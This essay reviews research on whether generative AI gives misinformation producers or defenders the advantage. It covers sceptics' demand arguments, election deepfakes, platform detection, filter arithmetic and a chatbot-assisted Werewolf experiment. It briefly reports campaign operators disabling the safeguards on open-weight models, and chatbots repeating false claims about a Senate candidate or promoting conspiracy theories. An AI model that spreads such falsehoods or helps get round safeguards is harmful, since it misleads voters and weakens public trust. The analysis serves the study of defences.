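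The disagreement with sceptics is clearest over the 2016 campaign in which Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted American Twitter users, 1% of whom saw 70% of the agency's content. Schroeder and colleagues think the campaign was limited by human labour, and that AI could remove this limit, whereas a sceptic would say it was limited by its audience.

### Limited demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that producing more misinformation increases its spread only if people want more than they can already find. They see little sign of such unmet demand, because misinformation is already abundant and mostly free to read, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, active minority consumes most of it, and these people differ from others mainly in being more partisan or less trusting of institutions.

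Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about quality. Models can also improve reliable news, which people read far more of than misinformation. They estimate that misinformation's appeal would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to gain more reading overall. For example, if 99 of every 100 items people read are reliable, a 1% increase in reading of reliable items adds about one item. Misinformation would have to double its readership to add as many. But this compares amounts of reading, not harm, and reading one extra accurate article about football doesn't make up for reading one extra false article about a vaccine.

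In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the sceptical view against the 2024 elections. They examined all 78 cases of AI use in a *WIRED* magazine database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They estimated that content similar to each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Falsehoods made with simpler methods, such as slowing down a video, were also more common than AI fakes, by seven to one in one American count. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't need it to look polished.

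A database of known cases will miss text that nobody recognised as machine-written. A few hundred dollars per item is also cheap only when there are few items. Even at $15 each, a human writer's rate, the French agency's 8,913 articles would have cost about $134,000. But most of those articles attracted little attention, as we would expect if the demand argument is right.

A stronger reply is that producers can influence demand. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about President Zelenskyy. The campaign aimed to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, so researchers at Clemson University followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. People who search for a rumour add to its audience even if they doubt it.

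People can also come across falsehoods they never wanted, for example when they ask a chatbot about a political candidate. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the United States Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims.

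Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. Their argument is less secure in a country such as Mali, which *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes as having competing political actors and weak gatekeeping.

### What the sceptics have revised

Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the question after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they still think that AI has little effect on election results in democracies, and they point out that mass persuasion is hard by any method. For instance, an analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

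However, Simon and Altay now accept that cheaper high-quality content benefits misinformation producers proportionally more than reliable publishers. News organisations could already afford good writing, and they risk their reputations if they use AI carelessly. This weakens the 2023 argument about quality, although "proportionally more" could still be well short of 20 times. Simon and Altay also say that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information is available.

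Later results have weakened one of their supporting arguments, that a model might persuade better when the evidence supports the model's claims. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Their point that people in those experiments are paid to listen still holds.

Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect better tools to change their conclusion. A correction to their essay changed only the count of AI uses that were not deceptive, from "most" to exactly half. DiResta (2026) takes a middle position in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. She accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

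### What defenders can see

The argument that defenders gain more rests on how much platforms and AI companies can observe. An operator sees only their own accounts, while a platform sees everyone's and can compare when they post, what they share and where they log in. One discovery can then expose a whole network. OpenAI, for example, exposed the Russian operators' network when it found their reports to their superiors in ChatGPT. X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix.

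Models also save defenders time. A model can draft replies for volunteers who answer rumours in the evenings and compete with full-time propagandists. It can also write a different correction for each reader, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the 2024 debunking study.

*Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that safeguards give honest users better tools. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their best models ahead, and those models refuse some malicious requests. Producers who want no refusals have to use weaker models, pay to build their own or try to get around the safeguards.

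The agent campaigns reported in *The New York Times* are the most direct evidence against this. They ran on Chinese open-weight models, which are good enough for propaganda, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards. No AI company could read the prompts, so the platforms had to find the accounts themselves.

Platforms may also be reluctant to look for fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue, and that users often can't tell how many accounts are fake. Politicians who benefit from misleading content may not press for change.

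Schroeder and colleagues support using clearly labelled AI replies to send personal corrections in response to manipulation, but call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use the same system against its critics. They would allow such replies only with independent oversight and only against verified campaigns, partly because too many automated replies could drown out people. Under those limits, defenders would send far fewer messages than the technology allows.

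### When both sides invest more

The balance may depend on how much both sides invest, though these arguments treat it as fixed. AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe analysed this for invasions and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their models, growing investment by both sides first favours attackers and later defenders.

A simplified version of the cyberattack case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability q. Defenders fix the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those that defenders missed:

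usable flaws = 100 × q × (1 − q)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use nine. If each side finds half, attackers can use 25. But at 90% the number falls back to nine, and at 99% it falls to about one, because defenders have already fixed nearly everything that attackers discover.

Misinformation fits this pattern only in part. A platform has a finite number of accounts, login methods and recommendation rules, so defenders who search enough could find and close most of the openings that fake accounts use. But the number of possible lies has no limit, so after fact-checkers refute 100 stories, a producer can invent 100 more. If both sides invest more, defenders should therefore gain more in finding networks than in checking claims one at a time.

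Sandrini and Somogyi found a similar pattern for news in an economic analysis. As Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) summarise it in *Industrialized Deception*, early generative AI leads readers towards deceptive content, and benefits appear only after the technology passes certain thresholds. Neither model shows where social media stands today.

### Ten times as many false items

As an invented example, suppose a platform with no filter receives 100 false items a day, and language models then make production cheaper and raise the number to 1,000. A filter would have to remove 90% of the false items to bring the number that reaches users back to 100.

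| Share the filter stops | Get through, of 100 | Get through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |

A new filter must stop 90% of the 1,000 items to keep the number getting through at 100, and 99% to cut it to 10. In general, if output grows by a factor of k, the share that a filter misses must shrink to 1/k of what it was to keep the number getting through the same. If output grows tenfold, a platform that already stopped 90% of items would need to stop 99%.

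This calculation treats every item separately, but defenders do better when detecting one post can expose others. Suppose that each post has a 1% chance of exposing its whole network, and that the platform then removes all the network's accounts. If the operator plans 100 posts, the network will publish about 63 on average. If the operator plans 1,000, it will publish about 100, which is only 58% more. The operator can avoid this limit by dividing the 1,000 posts equally among ten unconnected networks, which would publish about 634 between them. But each network would need its own hosting, accounts and habits, and a language model reduces only some of the work of setting these up.

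Fixed attention does not by itself stop false items from gaining views as their number grows. Suppose readers have time for 10,000 views a day, and the platform carries 9,900 honest items and 100 false ones. If the feed chooses at random, the false items get 100 views. With 1,000 false items and no filter, they get about 917, because they take views from honest items. The demand argument also assumes that only certain readers want false content and that they already see as much as they want. In that case, the false items still get 100 views in total, and each gets a tenth as many as before. Swarms are worrying partly because their accounts could like and share one another's posts, which would push false items into the feeds of people who never looked for them.

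Stricter filtering also removes more honest posts. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 false posts and 9,900 honest ones. Stopping 90% of the false posts means wrongly removing 1% of the honest ones, and stopping 99% means wrongly removing 5%. The stricter setting stops 90 more false posts but removes 396 more honest ones, or 4.4 for each additional false post stopped. A platform might accept that during a campaign urging people to drink bleach, but would be unlikely to accept it for celebrity gossip.

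### A game with chatbots on both sides

In the *Sword and Shield* experiment, both sides could use a language model. Lim and colleagues had 25 people play an online version of the party game Werewolf in groups of five. One player in each group was a secret "disinformer", who had to promote an opinion on a subject such as euthanasia and post at least one falsehood per round. The others were a moderator and three ordinary users. All five could search the web and consult a chatbot that ran on an open-weight model without safeguards. After each of four rounds, the group voted on who the disinformer was.

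In 20 votes across the five groups, players picked the disinformer five times, and one vote tied. Picking at random among the four players other than the moderator would also have succeeded about five times. Some of the failures had little to do with AI. In one group, a user kept claiming to be the disinformer, and in another, players agreed to take turns accusing one another so everyone could collect a bonus.

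Judging by the reported percentages, the disinformers used the chatbot about 20 times each, most often for advice on strategy, while the moderators used it about eight times each. The instructions required moderators to use it roughly that often, so they evidently saw little reason to use it more. Three users asked the chatbot to identify the disinformer, but its suggestions rarely matched their votes, and one user ignored suggestions that were correct.

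Good editing mattered more than access to the model. The two disinformers who relied most on unedited output attracted the most suspicion, while the three who escaped detection either revised the output carefully or wrote their own falsehoods. One disinformer received a garbled life expectancy figure, tried to make it more false, and accidentally posted the correct figure.

The experiment can't show who gained more, because no group played without chatbots. To measure that, researchers would need four versions of the game: chatbots for no one, for only the disinformers, for only the other players, and for everyone. Opinions moved towards the disinformers' position in only three of eight measurements, and by at most one point on a seven-point scale. Current models are much more capable than the one used in the game, but that could help either side.

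### Distrust of true content

Misinformation can also do harm without anyone believing it, by making people doubt what is true. In the random-feed example, the false share of what readers see rises from 1% to 9%. Readers who can't tell which items are false would be right to trust every item a little less, including the true ones. Loth and colleagues describe an extreme version, Ferrara's "Generative AI Paradox". Ferrara argues that when checking evidence takes far more resources than faking it, people will rationally discount all digital evidence.

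People have already dismissed real evidence as fake in individual cases. During the 2024 American election campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and the plane was angled away from them (Atlantic Council, 2024). Politicians can exploit such doubts by calling real evidence AI-generated, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend". Simon and Altay found only limited evidence that the tactic works, and they think it depends more on whether people already trust the politician than on the technology.

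Asking a chatbot may not settle whether an image or recording is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

Experiments show that a deepfake can make people distrust other media too, at least briefly. In a small German study that Simon and Altay cite, people who saw a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. They saw only one short video, and the researchers did not test them again later.

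*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments in which 1,223 participants read a misleading article by an AI. Warning them in advance lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Debunking the article's content did reduce its influence, but only the warning and the debunking together eliminated it. Loth and colleagues cite research in which disclosing that an AI wrote a text generally made it seem less trustworthy, though the effect was smaller among people who knew more about AI. Labeling may therefore reduce trust in honest publishers but not in producers who hide their use of AI.

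So far, Simon and Altay see little evidence that people have begun to doubt everything. Doubt may instead push people towards sources they already know. In one study that Simon and Altay cite, news coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news. A shift towards familiar sources would protect established newspapers but hurt honest newcomers that readers have no reason to trust yet.
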